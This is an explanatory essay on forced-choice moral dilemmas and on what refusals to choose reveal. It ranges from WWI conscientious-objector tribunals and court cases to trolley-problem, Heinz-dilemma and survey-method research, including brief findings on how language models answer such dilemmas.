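*And If Your Sister Was About to Be Raped…?* (Beach Combing, 2017) collects several exchanges from that year. One board member told an objector to suppose he had a pistol handy. The man said he would never have such a weapon in his hand, and when the board member insisted, he said he would not use it but would put his body in front of his mother and sisters. Another objector, asked about a German soldier attacking his father, said he would run away. A third said he would do nothing to save his sister, but he had recently beaten up a man for insulting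 her. The beating is much better evidence than any hypothetical answer because he actually did it, though a man can lose his temper and still believe he was wrong to.

The most famous reply came from the writer Lytton Strachey at the Hampstead tribunal in March 1916. Accounts of his exact words differ, and Beattie's Book Blog (2014) gives the version that his biographer Michael Holroyd considered correct. Asked what he would do if he saw a German soldier trying to rape his sister, Strachey said, "I would attempt to come … between them", with a pause in the middle. Strachey was homosexual, and the pause made the answer a sexual joke at the tribunal's expense.

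Neither answer to the question about his sister could have shown that Strachey was lying, also because he didn't claim to object to all wars. Spartacus Educational's *Lytton Strachey* reports that when the tribunal asked whether he did, he said, "Oh no, not at all. Only this one." A man who objects to one particular war can consistently fight off a rapist. The tribunal refused him the status of an objector, but *The Other Strachey* (Lethbridge, 2025) notes that he eventually got his exemption on medical grounds.

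Pacifists continued to hear the question for decades. The Mennonite theologian John Howard Yoder answered it at book length in *What Would You Do?* (1983). He argued that it rests on unstated assumptions that the outcome depends on the defender's decision alone, that the defender knows what the attacker will do if not stopped, and that an attempt to kill the attacker will succeed. But the attempt might fail and make things worse, the attacker might relent, somebody else might arrive, or the defender might die in the victim's place. Yoder thought the question leaves out these possibilities by presenting killing as the only alternative to letting the crime happen.

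A tribunal could have ruled all of this out by stipulation, and Yoder would still have owed it an answer. His other complaint is harder to answer. Even if I would be right to kill the attacker, it doesn't follow that I should join an army. The attacker is guilty and is committing the crime in front of me. A soldier kills people who may have done nothing wrong, on the orders of a government whose reasons he may not know. A person could therefore approve of defending a sister but reject serving in a war. The tribunals had a problem of external validity, which the Fellowship had already identified in its line about soldiers and policemen.

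### A soldier for Armageddon

An American case tested the same reasoning in court. Conscription law let a man claim exemption if his religious training and belief made him conscientiously opposed to "participation in war in any form". Anthony Sicurella was a Jehovah's Witness, and a form asked him when, if ever, he believed in the use of force. He answered that he would use it only to defend "Kingdom Interests", including the Witnesses themselves and their preaching, meetings and property. He said he would not carry weapons and would retreat when he could. The Department of Justice agreed that he was sincere but recommended refusing the exemption because he would fight in some circumstances. He refused to join up, and a court convicted him.

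In *Sicurella v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The government argued that Witnesses would fight at Armageddon and in any "theocratic war" that Jehovah commanded. It no longer claimed that willingness to defend oneself, one's home or one's family disqualified an objector, so the question that the British tribunals had relied on was not in dispute.

The Court assumed this was true and ruled that it didn't matter. As far as the justices knew, Jehovah had given no such command since Biblical times, and the Witnesses, given their theology, did not seem to expect another. At Armageddon, they would fight without physical weapons. Congress had been thinking of "real shooting wars" between nations, with bombs, tanks and planes, and Sicurella objected to taking part in all of those.

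Justice Reed argued in dissent that the law required opposition to war in any form, which excluded a man whose conscience allowed him to fight in wars that Jehovah approved. Justice Minton, also dissenting, complained that Sicurella "reserves the right to choose the wars in which he will fight". Their reasoning resembles Huemer's argument that one imaginary case can refute a universal claim. The majority avoided this objection by reading the law as concerned only with the wars that people actually face.

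Unlike a refuser, Sicurella told the government what he would do, and everybody believed him, but the justices still disagreed about whether his answer should count. Even a reliable answer about a counterfactual choice doesn't settle whether that choice is relevant to the decision at hand. The majority thought that what Sicurella would do at Armageddon was irrelevant to a draft board deciding whether to send him to an ordinary war.

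The decision later helped Muhammad Ali, whose conscientious objector claim had also failed before an appeal board. The Department of Justice had given the board three grounds for rejecting the claim, and the government eventually admitted that two were invalid. In *Clay, aka Ali v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Sicurella* and reversed Ali's conviction, because the board had not given its reasons and nobody could tell which ground it had relied on.

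## Is refusing the same as choosing, and is there a third option?

Anthony Sicurella told his draft board under what circumstances he would fight. People who would rather not say what they would do often hear that not choosing is itself a choice. Whether that is true depends on what happens after they refuse.

### What follows from a refusal

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* (1979), an SS doctor at Auschwitz tells Sophie that she may keep one of her two children and must choose which. She says she can't choose. When the doctor tells his aide to send both children to their deaths, Sophie gives up her daughter. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan et al., 2020) uses the story as an example of a symmetrical dilemma, since any reason Sophie has for not choosing one child applies equally to the other.

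The table sets her case beside the trolley, Jim and the twenty captives, and a bare question with no story attached.

| Case | Options offered | What follows from refusing | Is refusing the same as choosing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trolley switch | Throw it (one dies) or leave it (five die) | Five die | Yes, the result is the same as for leaving it |
| Jim | Shoot one captive or decline | Pedro shoots all twenty | Only with an amendment, because somebody else does the killing |
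| Sophie | Keep her son or keep her daughter | Both children die | Only with an amendment, because neither option has this result |
| "Which is worse, one death or five?" | One or five | Nothing | No |

In the switch version of the trolley problem, doing nothing is one of the options. A passer-by who refuses to take part and walks away leaves five people to die, just as if he had decided to. His refusal counts as a choice only if he knows about the switch and has time to use it. Someone who is still deciding when the trolley goes past hasn't chosen anything. But if he knew he had thirty seconds and kept thinking for a minute, people can reasonably treat his delay as a decision.

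Jim's refusal to choose also has the same result as one of his options, since all twenty captives die whether he says no or says nothing. He knowingly leaves them to a man who has said he will have them shot, and that is enough for us to ask him for his reasons. But people who tell Jim that he has made a choice usually mean that he has chosen twenty deaths, which is misleading because Pedro would do the killing.

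When Sophie refuses, she chooses neither of the doctor's options. A defender of the slogan can say that she had a third option, which was to lose both children. This is true, and it counts heavily against refusing, because the child she would have kept dies too and nobody is better off. Even tossing a coin would save one child. She might still refuse because naming a child would make her take part in a murder. The rabbis who said that a group must all die rather than hand over one member accepted the same kind of outcome.

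Declining to answer a question about a dilemma is a choice, but only a choice not to answer. It doesn't settle who dies, whereas a passer-by who faces the dilemma and walks away does. A person who says "I'd rather not compare deaths" hasn't ranked one death above five, or five above one, and nobody can tell from those words alone which ranking they would give.

### The same result, done differently

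Refusing and choosing may be different acts even when they have the same result. Suppose three passers-by could each divert a trolley from five workmen but leave the switch alone. The first hates one of the workmen and is glad to let him die. The second thinks he has no right to turn a trolley onto anybody, and the third panics. Five people die in each case, but few of us would judge the three men alike.

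A column in the New Statesman (2025) defends turning the trolley on the ground that you don't intend the death of the man on the side track. Someone who turns it would be glad if he got away. The same test works for people who do nothing. If the five workmen jumped clear, the second passer-by would be delighted and the first disappointed.

What a person was already doing also matters. "I refused to choose" is a much worse excuse from the tram driver than from a passer-by, because in Thomson's view the driver kills the five if he fails to steer away.

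Utilitarians will reply that this makes no difference to the five. If the question is which result the passer-by should bring about, they have a point, and he can't improve his case by calling his decision a refusal. But to judge what he did, or what sort of person he is, we need to know why he left the switch alone. The slogan shows that he is answerable for a result he foresaw and could have prevented, but not that he did the same thing as a man who wanted that result.

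### Amy and the druggist

This report has so far treated the listed options as the only ones. Many people who refuse a dilemma don't accept that, and the best-known is an eleven-year-old girl.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg measured moral development by asking children about dilemmas and scoring their reasons on a scale of six stages. In one dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist sells the only drug that might save her for far more than Heinz can pay. In Kohlberg's usual telling, Heinz has tried to borrow the money from everyone he knows and has raised about half. He asks the druggist to lower the price or let him pay later, and the druggist refuses. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug.

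Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) describes how two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, answered the Heinz dilemma. Jake was clear from the start that Heinz should steal the drug, because a life is worth more than money. Amy said Heinz shouldn't steal it, but his wife shouldn't die either. She thought he might borrow the money or find some other way. If he stole the drug, he might go to jail, and then his wife might get sick again with nobody to get her more of it. Amy wanted Heinz and the druggist to talk it out, and was sure the druggist would help if he understood what would happen to the wife.

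Kohlberg's interviewers follow the first question with others that vary the story, to bring out the structure of a child's reasoning. Amy's interviewer also kept asking why Heinz shouldn't steal. Gilligan thought Amy took the repetition to mean that her answers were wrong or that nobody had heard them. Amy became less confident and eventually fell back on saying that Heinz might not know how to give his wife the drug. Jake's answers were scored as a mixture of stages three and four, and Amy's as a mixture of two and three, a full stage lower.

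Gilligan's explanation was that the two children had heard different questions. Jake considered whether Heinz should act, assuming that acting meant stealing, while Amy assumed that Heinz should act and considered whether stealing was a good way to do it. WordDisk's *In a Different Voice* summarises Gilligan's wider charge that Kohlberg had built his theory on a sample of boys and that his scoring favoured reasoning from principles over reasoning about relationships. Other researchers later challenged her analysis. But even if boys and girls reason in the same way, it is fair to ask why a child should lose marks for looking for a way to save the wife without stealing.

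Someone who thinks that stipulations bind can answer that Amy was resisting the terms of the story, because Heinz had already tried to borrow the money and the druggist had already refused to let him pay later. This is partly right, but the story reports only one refusal and doesn't say that the druggist could never be persuaded. If the interviewer wanted to know how Amy weighed theft against death, they could have told her that every other way had failed and asked again. Repeating the original question left Amy to guess what was wrong with her answer.

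The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck (1996), in *Ethics as Design*, argued that most moral problems need Amy's kind of thinking. She compared them to engineering design problems. An engineer planning a bridge has to devise the possible designs herself, often before she knows everything about the site, rather than pick the one correct answer from a list. Several designs may be acceptable, each with different advantages, while others will clearly fail. Whitbeck thought that philosophers tend to present moral problems as multiple-choice questions because they take the position of a judge, who assesses what somebody else did or proposes to do. Heinz is in the engineer's position because he has to come up with the options himself.

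The comparison also shows when a dilemma is unavoidable. Sometimes no bridge can meet both the budget and the safety rules, and someone must decide which to give up. Amy's answer is good advice while Heinz still has time to try other options. If he has tried everything and his wife has a day to live, he has to answer Kohlberg's question of whether to steal the drug.

### Thomson's third track

Thomson used an added option for the opposite purpose. Instead of helping the passer-by out of the dilemma, it was supposed to show him that he must do nothing. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she gave up her earlier view that he may throw the switch, and imagined that he could also send the trolley down a third track and kill himself. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

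1. A bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself may not turn it onto the one workman instead.
2. He doesn't have to turn it onto himself. It would be admirable to give up his life for the five, but morality doesn't require it.
3. So if he is unwilling to die, he must let the trolley run on.
4. In the original case no track leads to him. But if he wouldn't have paid with his own life, he still isn't entitled to make the workman pay with his.

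If she is right, the passer-by at the switch and the person on the footbridge should both do nothing, so there is no difference between the cases to explain. Oxford University Press, in its summary of her paper, says that the trolley problem becomes a "nonproblem".

The first step is persuasive ("how dare he", Thomson wrote of a bystander who spares himself and kills the workman). The fourth is much less persuasive, because it makes what he may do depend on what he would choose in a different situation. Suppose a mayor can divert a flood from five hundred houses to ten. If she could send the water to either her own house or a neighbour's, and she chose the neighbour's, we would think badly of her. But if her house is on a hill and the water can't reach it, most of us would judge the diversion without asking what she would have done if she lived lower down.

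The argument also seems to permit a bystander who really would have died for the five to kill the workman. Thomson gave two replies. First, she thought a readiness to die for five strangers was a defect rather than a virtue, and compared such a bystander to a man who volunteers all his organs as soon as he hears that five patients need them. Second, she said the altruist can't assume that the workman is equally altruistic and would consent. In *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem* (2013), Di Nucci objected that the second reply begs the question, since people who approve of turning the trolley think it permissible without the workman's consent.

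Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser had already put the three-track case to the public. When the person at the switch was "you", 48 per cent of respondents said you should turn the trolley onto the one person, 34 per cent said you should turn it onto yourself, and 18 per cent said you should do nothing. They concluded that most people disagree with Thomson. Di Nucci pointed out that Thomson's argument was supposed to change people's minds about the original case, and that Huebner and Hauser hadn't asked respondents about that case afterwards.

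He therefore surveyed 152 people online. Of the 45 who saw the ordinary switch case first, 67 per cent said they should throw the switch. The figure was 39 per cent among the 75 who had first answered the version with self-sacrifice, and 56 per cent among the 32 who had first answered a version with a stranger on each side track.

The results are weaker than Di Nucci's description of them as overwhelming. The difference between 67 and 39 per cent is statistically significant, but he admits in a footnote that the difference between 56 and 39 is not, so the survey can't show that the thought of dying oneself caused the change. Reading any three-track story might have caused some of it. Among respondents who saw the self-sacrifice version first, half chose to do nothing in it, compared with 18 per cent in Huebner and Hauser's earlier study, which used the same wording. Di Nucci also asked what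 people *should* do but reported the answers as views about what is *permissible*. Someone who thinks throwing the switch is permissible but not required could reasonably have answered "I do nothing".

Di Nucci is more convincing when he says the usual verdict on the switch is unstable. Readers who have just thought about another option, whatever it was, may not give the answer philosophers expect.

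### What people choose from a longer list

Some researchers have offered respondents a third option. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 people about a war in which sacrificing civilians would save soldiers. Respondents could sacrifice all of the civilians, none of them, or only some, which would save more soldiers than sacrificing none but fewer than sacrificing all. In at least one version of the problem, 71 per cent chose a compromise of this kind.

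Guzmán and colleagues tested whether the compromisers were just splitting the difference because they couldn't decide. They checked whether each person's answers across the different versions were consistent, using a standard from economics called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Roughly, a person fails it if some of their choices imply that they prefer one option to another while the rest imply the reverse. The compromisers' judgements passed. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) stressed this consistency in *Reply to Greene*, part of a later exchange with the psychologist Joshua Greene, which they thought his theory of two competing mental processes couldn't explain. Many of the compromisers had a coherent view that matched neither extreme, but a questionnaire offering only the two extremes would have recorded them as favouring one or the other.

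Compromise is possible only when the thing at stake can be divided. Two patients can't share one donor kidney, so the obvious third option there is to leave the decision to chance. McElfresh and colleagues asked 62 people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in 15 cases that varied the patients' ages, drinking and number of young dependents, and let them answer "flip a coin". They chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, about 30 per cent. Another 60 people answered the same questions without the coin option.

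Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient underestimated the more popular patient's share in the second group, where people couldn't flip a coin. That method gave the patient 77 per cent of the vote in the first group, compared with 83 per cent in the second. Discarding the coin flips gave 89 per cent, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70 per cent of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient without the coin option.

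Many of the people who flipped a coin therefore probably leaned towards one patient, which gives some support to the accusation that people who refuse to choose secretly have a preference. But a person may lean towards the younger patient and still think a slight preference is a poor reason to let the other one die, in which case flipping a coin is their considered answer.

Language models almost never chose to flip a coin, while people did so far more often. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave similar cases to models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more than the other models but still less than people did. Replacing the coin with "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. The researchers then trained four smaller models on people's answers.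 These models did start flipping coins, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person whose answer they were predicting had chosen a patient.

The largest collection of added options comes from Choi, Yang and colleagues' *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026). Their MoralAltDataset has 307 dilemmas, about half adapted from film plots and half about decisions an AI system might face. Each dilemma has two original options and two added ones, a compromise and a "reframed" option that changes the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in a person the original options ignored. Five people answered each dilemma, and the majority answer was one of the added options about 60 per cent of the time.

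This result is less impressive than it sounds, because half of the options were added ones and random answers would have picked them half the time. The compromises won 35 to 38 per cent of the dilemmas, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. The reframed options did no better than chance. People also rarely chose either kind of added option in the film dilemmas about safety and security.

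Models' answers depended heavily on who had written the added options. Human annotators wrote them for 164 of the dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

| Who answered | Chose an added option written by people | Chose an added option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 90% |
| Average of 15 models | 41% | 82% |

Models from other companies showed the same pattern, so GPT-5 recognising its own work doesn't fully explain it. Models may favour model-written text. But the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, and Choi and colleagues caution that differences between the dilemmas may explain part of the gap. The instructions also favoured compromises, because they told models to consider whether an option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. Under a more neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of choosing added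 options fell from 66 to 53 per cent. Choosing the third option therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model judged the first two inadequate.

### What it costs to close an exit

A defender of forced dilemmas can rule out every third option by stipulating, for example, that the druggist will never give in, that the passer-by can't reach the track, or that the hospital has banned coins. These stipulations are legitimate, and some change almost nothing else about the case. Giving the workmen ear protection, for example, doesn't change the question about killing one to save five. In Jim's story, the armed soldiers already present rule out the other options.

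An interviewer who rules out Amy's alternatives to theft loses more information. Once she knows that no loan or conversation can work, she has to say whether theft is worse than letting the wife die, and the interviewer learns how she ranks the two. She may well rank them as Jake did. But the interviewer can no longer learn whether she is good at finding a way to avoid both, and a scale of moral maturity should presumably give some credit for that.

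Keeping the passer-by off the tracks is realistic enough, since bystanders usually are. If Thomson is right, though, it also hides the fact that the passer-by is forcing on somebody else a sacrifice he would refuse to make himself. Readers of the ordinary switch case may then approve of something they would reject if they noticed this.

Removing the option of a compromise or a coin flip changes what the answers mean. In the war dilemma, requiring the commander to sacrifice every civilian or none would remove an option many people thought was right, and their replies would only show which extreme they disliked less. In the kidney survey, people who weren't offered a coin flip gave 83 per cent of their votes to the more popular patient. A hospital that saw only this figure couldn't tell how many of those votes came from people who would rather have left the decision to chance.

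The hardest alternatives to rule out are the ones nobody has thought of yet. In Anscombe's example, the government might stall or fake the innocent man's escape. An author can rule out both, but to be sure of forcing the choice he must also stipulate that no other course exists and that the government knows this. Someone who then says "execute him" has answered the question, but no real government could apply that answer without first establishing that it had no alternative.

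## What do forced answers from people measure?

Readers may not believe a story that says no other course exists. Sprigge, for example, suspected that people who condemn the sheriff still half expect his lie to come out. Psychologists have since checked whether participants accept what a story tells them. Survey researchers have studied a different worry, that some people have no view until a questionnaire makes them pick one.

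### Readers who do not believe the story

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, gave people in New York and Boston one of four versions of the footbridge case. In each, a bystander called Joe can stop a trolley by dropping a workman wearing a heavy backpack in front of it. Joe pushes the workman with his hands, pushes him with a pole, opens a trapdoor with a switch beside the workman, or opens it with a switch some distance away. The text rules out the usual alternatives, since Joe is too light to stop the trolley himself and has no time to take the backpack off the workman. They acknowledged in the instructions that the story might be unrealistic and asked participants to "suspend disbelief".

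Of 664 participants, 31 reported that they could not or would not do so. Greene and colleagues called them "conscious realists" and excluded them from the analysis, along with 10 people who were confused. In a second experiment, which used other trolley stories, they excluded 44 people for the same reasons and kept 366.

They also suspected that some of the people they kept were realists without knowing it, and were replacing the story's assumptions with more plausible ones. So after giving a verdict, each participant estimated how likely Joe's action was to turn out as described, worse or better in the real world. People who thought a worse result more likely rated the action as less acceptable. In the second experiment, the estimated chance of the plan working as described also predicted the ratings.

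Greene and colleagues thought this gave only limited support to their suspicion. Participants might have disapproved first and then given a pessimistic estimate to justify themselves, and a correlation cannot show which came first. Disbelief also did not fully explain their judgments. After allowing for the estimates, people still thought it worse to push the man with a pole than to drop him through a trapdoor by using a switch beside him, so they seem to have been reacting partly to the pushing.

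In *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions* (2018), Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues report seven studies in which they told 968 participants explicitly what an action would lead to. Participants still used their own estimates of the probabilities, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements. In their journal article, *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), they warn that features such as intention may affect verdicts partly by changing how likely an outcome seems.

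Readers can therefore see other differences between two cases that were written to differ in only one way. If the author changes only the method of killing, from flipping a switch to shoving someone, a reader who thinks the shove is less likely to work is comparing cases that differ in both method and chance of success.

### What silent disbelief does to a verdict

A participant who wants as few people as possible to die might think that the push has a probability *p* of stopping the trolley, and that each of the five workmen has a probability *q* of getting clear without help. If Joe does nothing, she expects 5(1 − *q*) deaths. If he pushes the man, she expects 1 + 5(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), because the man dies for certain and the five are still in danger if the push fails. Pushing saves lives on average only if *p*(1 − *q*) is greater than one-fifth. The probabilities below are invented.

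| What she believes | Chance the push works | Chance each workman escapes anyway | Expected deaths if Joe pushes | Expected deaths if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story as told | 100% | 0% | 1 | 5 |
| The push might fail | 50% | 0% | 3.5 | 5 |
| The push might fail and the men might jump clear | 50% | 70% | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| The push will almost certainly fail | 15% | 0% | 5.25 | 5 |

In the last two rows she will say that Joe should not push. A researcher would probably record her as someone who rejects killing one person to save five, even though she counted deaths as strictly as a utilitarian would. The researcher could make the opposite mistake about somebody who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, but who approves of throwing the switch because he half expects the man on the side track to get away.

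Körner, Joffe and Deutsch (2019), in *When skeptical, stick with the norm*, found that people make more deontological judgements when a dilemma is implausible, meaning they more often follow a rule such as "do not kill" instead of weighing consequences. They considered two explanations. People may expect smaller benefits from a plan that sounds unlikely to work, or they may feel reactance, which is resistance to what seems like a restriction on their freedom to choose.

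If reactance is part of the explanation, some of the people who tick "do not push" are objecting to the question and would have refused to choose if they had been given that option. The forced-choice format counts their objection as a choice not to push. Whether or not reactance plays a part, an implausible story makes strict opponents of killing look more common than they are. Fuller descriptions seem to have the opposite effect. When experimenters spell out the action and all its consequences, more people choose to sacrifice one person for several, and they decide faster.

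### Dumbfounded, or unconvinced?

The best-known claim about people who resist a stipulation comes from Jonathan Haidt's original interviews about moral stories. In one story, a brother and sister sleep together once, and in another, a woman cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research. Haidt called people "morally dumbfounded" when they kept condemning an act after running out of reasons. At the start, 20 per cent of participants said the siblings had done nothing wrong, and only 32 per cent said so after the interviewer had challenged everyone's reasons. Haidt took this stubbornness as evidence that people condemn such acts on feeling and look for reasons afterwards.

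This works only if participants believed that nobody was harmed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked them in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, and many did not. A person who thinks that siblings who do this will probably regret it has an ordinary reason to disapprove. The interviewer rejected that reason because the story ruled it out, but the participant still held it.

Royzman and colleagues then looked for people who had no supporting reason of this kind. They found 14, and only 3 of them disapproved of what the siblings did. If that is typical, hardly anyone is dumbfounded in Haidt's sense.

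Fourteen people is a small group, and the objection that Greene and colleagues raised against their own results applies here too. Someone disgusted by the story may decide that it must have been harmful because they want a reason. In another of Haidt's results, a distracting task during the interview left more participants dumbfounded but did not change their verdicts. They may have had reasons but been too busy to put them into words, or the reasons may never have affected their verdicts.

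Still, a dumbfounded participant and a person who openly disputes the facts can both believe that somebody would get hurt. The first is seen as irrational for giving the verdict she is asked for, and the second as difficult for saying "I don't believe that". Similarly, some of the participants whom Greene and colleagues kept had doubts like those of the 31 people they left out. Leaving those 31 out probably changed the averages little, since they made up less than 5 per cent of the sample. But the doubts among those who remained can be detected only because the researchers asked about probabilities afterwards.

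Some people who object openly may still be evading the question, as Scott Alexander's friend seemed to be when he brought up tissue types. A researcher can check by asking whether they would approve if the plan did work.

### Offering "no opinion"

Even a reader who believes every word may have had no view before the researcher asked. Survey designers have argued for decades about whether to offer such people a "no opinion" option. The traditional advice was to include it, so that people without an opinion would not have to make one up. Others suspected that some people who do have opinions would choose it to avoid working out what they are. Researchers call this satisficing, which here means giving an answer that is good enough to get to the next question.

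Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested the two positions with nine experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education were most likely to choose "no opinion". People also chose it more often if they answered secretly instead of aloud or put in little effort, and more often towards the end of the questionnaire.

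If the "no opinion" option had been filtering out people without opinions, removing it should have made the answers worse, because those people would now be guessing. Krosnick and colleagues checked whether people's answers were consistent over time and whether they responded to a deliberate change in the question. Removing the option did not make the answers worse on either measure. The researchers concluded that offering it may not improve the data and may hide some real opinions.

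This is the best evidence in favour of forcing an answer, and many survey researchers now treat it as settled. Others have recently called for a second look, partly because the data come from interviews held around 1990, face to face or by telephone. The evidence may also not apply to trolley problems, because household surveys mostly ask about things people have met before, such as taxes or public services. Hardly anyone has thought about shoving a man with a backpack off a bridge, so people may have no existing opinion to report. That would help explain the unstable verdicts in Di Nucci's survey.

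The findings on education also matter when researchers let people skip the question and analyse only the answers they get. People with less schooling will be missing more often, so the results will underrepresent their views where these differ from other people's.

### Refusing to name a price

Economists deal with refusals more openly, because they need to arrive at a monetary value. In a method called contingent valuation, they value something that nobody sells, such as a clean river, by describing a plan to protect it and asking people how much extra tax they would pay. Some people answer "nothing" because the river is worth nothing to them or because they have no money to spare. Others answer "nothing" because they think that a factory upstream should pay, or that it is wrong to put a price on nature. Economists call the second kind a protest answer, and usually identify it by asking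 people their reasons.

The next step is a matter of judgement. Suppose that, of 100 people asked about the river, 60 offer an average of $50 each, 15 don't care about it, and 25 protest. These figures are also invented.

| Treatment of the 25 protesters | Average value per person |
|---|---|
| Count them as zeros | $30 |
| Drop them | $40 |
| Estimate their values from similar people, at an average of $60 | $45 |

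The estimated value of the river is 50% higher on the last line than on the first, though nobody has changed an answer. Dropping the protesters isn't neutral, even though it adds nothing to the data, because applying the resulting $40 to the whole population assumes that the protesters too value the river at $40 on average. Those who think that the factory should pay, or that the river is priceless, may care about it a great deal. Others may be using the protest as a respectable excuse for not wanting to pay.

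Counting protesters as zeros is reasonable when estimating how many people would vote for the tax, because a person who objects to it in principle would presumably vote against it. But it is a mistake when estimating how much people care about the river, because someone can object to the tax and still care about the river.

### How many patients are worth a hundred?

Health researchers ask for even less comfortable comparisons in a person trade-off, where people say how many patients would have to be cured of one condition to do as much good as curing 100 patients of another. Health planners can use the answers to decide how much weight to give different illnesses. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2004), in *REFUSALS TO MAKE TRADE-OFFS*, give the example of chronic pain and paraplegia, and report that many people refuse to make the trade.

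People refuse in two ways. Some say that curing 100 people of one condition is as good as curing 100 of the other, even when one is clearly less serious. Others say that no number of people cured of the less serious condition would be enough, or that it would take millions. Damschroder and her colleagues have studied these refusals instead of discarding them. They found that the context of the task and people's emotions affect refusals, and in 2007 they examined whether posing the choice differently would make people more willing to trade.

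Both kinds of refusal can be given as numbers, so they are easy to miss. In an invented example, six of ten respondents trade, and say that 200, 200, 300, 500, 500 and 1,000 cures of chronic pain would equal 100 cures of paraplegia. Of the four who refuse, two say 100 and two say a million. The average is 450 for the six who trade, but more than 200,000 for all ten, because of two people who probably did not mean "a million" as a measurement.

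Using the median, the middle value, does not reliably solve the problem. It is 400 with or without the refusers only because the two who said 100 happen to balance the two who said a million. If all four had said 100, the median for the group would have fallen to 200, and paraplegia would have looked half as serious relative to chronic pain.

A person who says that curing 100 people of chronic pain is as good as curing 100 people of paraplegia may hold the moral view that every patient has the same claim to treatment, however ill, and that a health service should not rank them. If so, she has given a view about fairness and declined to compare how bad the two conditions are. A researcher who takes her to mean that chronic pain is as bad as paraplegia has attributed to her a belief she would probably find absurd.

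### Mice, electric shocks and money

Forced answers would matter most if they predicted what people do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with a staged choice. Participants first answered hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas. Some then had to choose between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five others receive it. The shock was fake, but they were not told so. A separate group only imagined the choice about the mice.

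About 66 per cent of people who only imagined the choice said they would shock the single mouse, according to ScienceAlert. The other third or so would have left the five mice to be shocked, roughly twice the rate among people who thought they were facing real animals. Answers to the earlier dilemmas did not predict what people did about the mice, but they did predict some of what people felt and thought while deciding.

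Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) argued in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the study had not answered its own question. They pointed out that they had published comparisons of this kind in 2014 and 2015, and that Bostyn and colleagues had replaced the human victims with mice and death with a shock. The substitution weakens the finding about prediction, because a person could consistently refuse to kill one human being to save five and see nothing wrong with shocking one mouse to spare five. The objection does not apply to the comparison between real and imagined mice, where the victims and the harm are the same.

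Another difficulty is that some participants later said they had seen through the set-up. Even when an experimenter uses a real laboratory to avoid the problems of fiction, participants may still not believe the story.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) defended their conclusion that people react differently to real and hypothetical dilemmas. In 2025, Bostyn published a replication and a more direct test, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, in which the victims were people and the shocks were real. Bostyn's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* describes three people sitting with electrodes on their wrists, two of whom will get a painful shock unless the participant redirects the current to the third. An earlier abstract, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, reports 438 participants.

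This time, answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. It made no difference whether participants had to act close to the victim or could act from a distance, although in written dilemmas people object much more to pushing a man than to operating a switch.

Every participant made the choice twice, and about a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Someone who shocked the one person in the first round might let the other two be shocked in the second. A researcher who saw only her first choice would have classed her as a utilitarian and missed her concern for fairness between the three. A single forced choice would also not have revealed the other reasons participants gave, which included wanting to avoid responsibility and, for some, thinking that pain is easier to bear when somebody shares it.

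In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) showed 301 online participants a trolley heading for bags of money instead of people. Each bag stood for another participant's $1 bonus. In each of 15 scenarios with different numbers of bags, participants could let the trolley destroy the bags on the main track or pull a lever and destroy those on the side track. The same people had answered hypothetical life-and-death trolley problems four or five years earlier.

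People whose old answers had always minimised deaths were about 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses every time. Given the long gap, this is decent evidence that at least some of them were not making up their answers on the spot.

But half of the scenarios behind that figure had one empty track, so there was nothing to sacrifice. Someone who fails to save five bonuses at no cost to anybody is careless or spiteful, and the old answers may have measured carelessness or spite. In the six scenarios with unequal numbers of bags on both tracks, the difference shrank to 7 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. More than four in five participants minimised the losses in all six, which left little variation to predict. A dollar is also a small loss. Traits such as callousness had predicted immoral choices in the hypothetical dilemmas, but did not predict them when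 money was at stake.

### Reading an answer and reading a refusal

On this evidence, a person's forced answer moderately predicts how they would act when the harm is real but minor. Nobody has shown that it predicts whether they would kill, and an experiment to test this would be unethical.

A forced answer doesn't reliably show a person's principles. In the footbridge dilemma, "don't push" may come from a conviction that killing is wrong, a belief that the push would fail, irritation with the question, or a guess. Researchers can separate these to some extent by asking how likely the plan is to work, as Greene and colleagues did, and by repeating the question some weeks later with different numbers. A person with a settled principle against killing should give the same answer whether the push would save five people or fifty, while someone who was worried about the odds may change their mind.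 Without these checks, a table of verdicts mixes moral disagreement with disagreement about whether the push would work.

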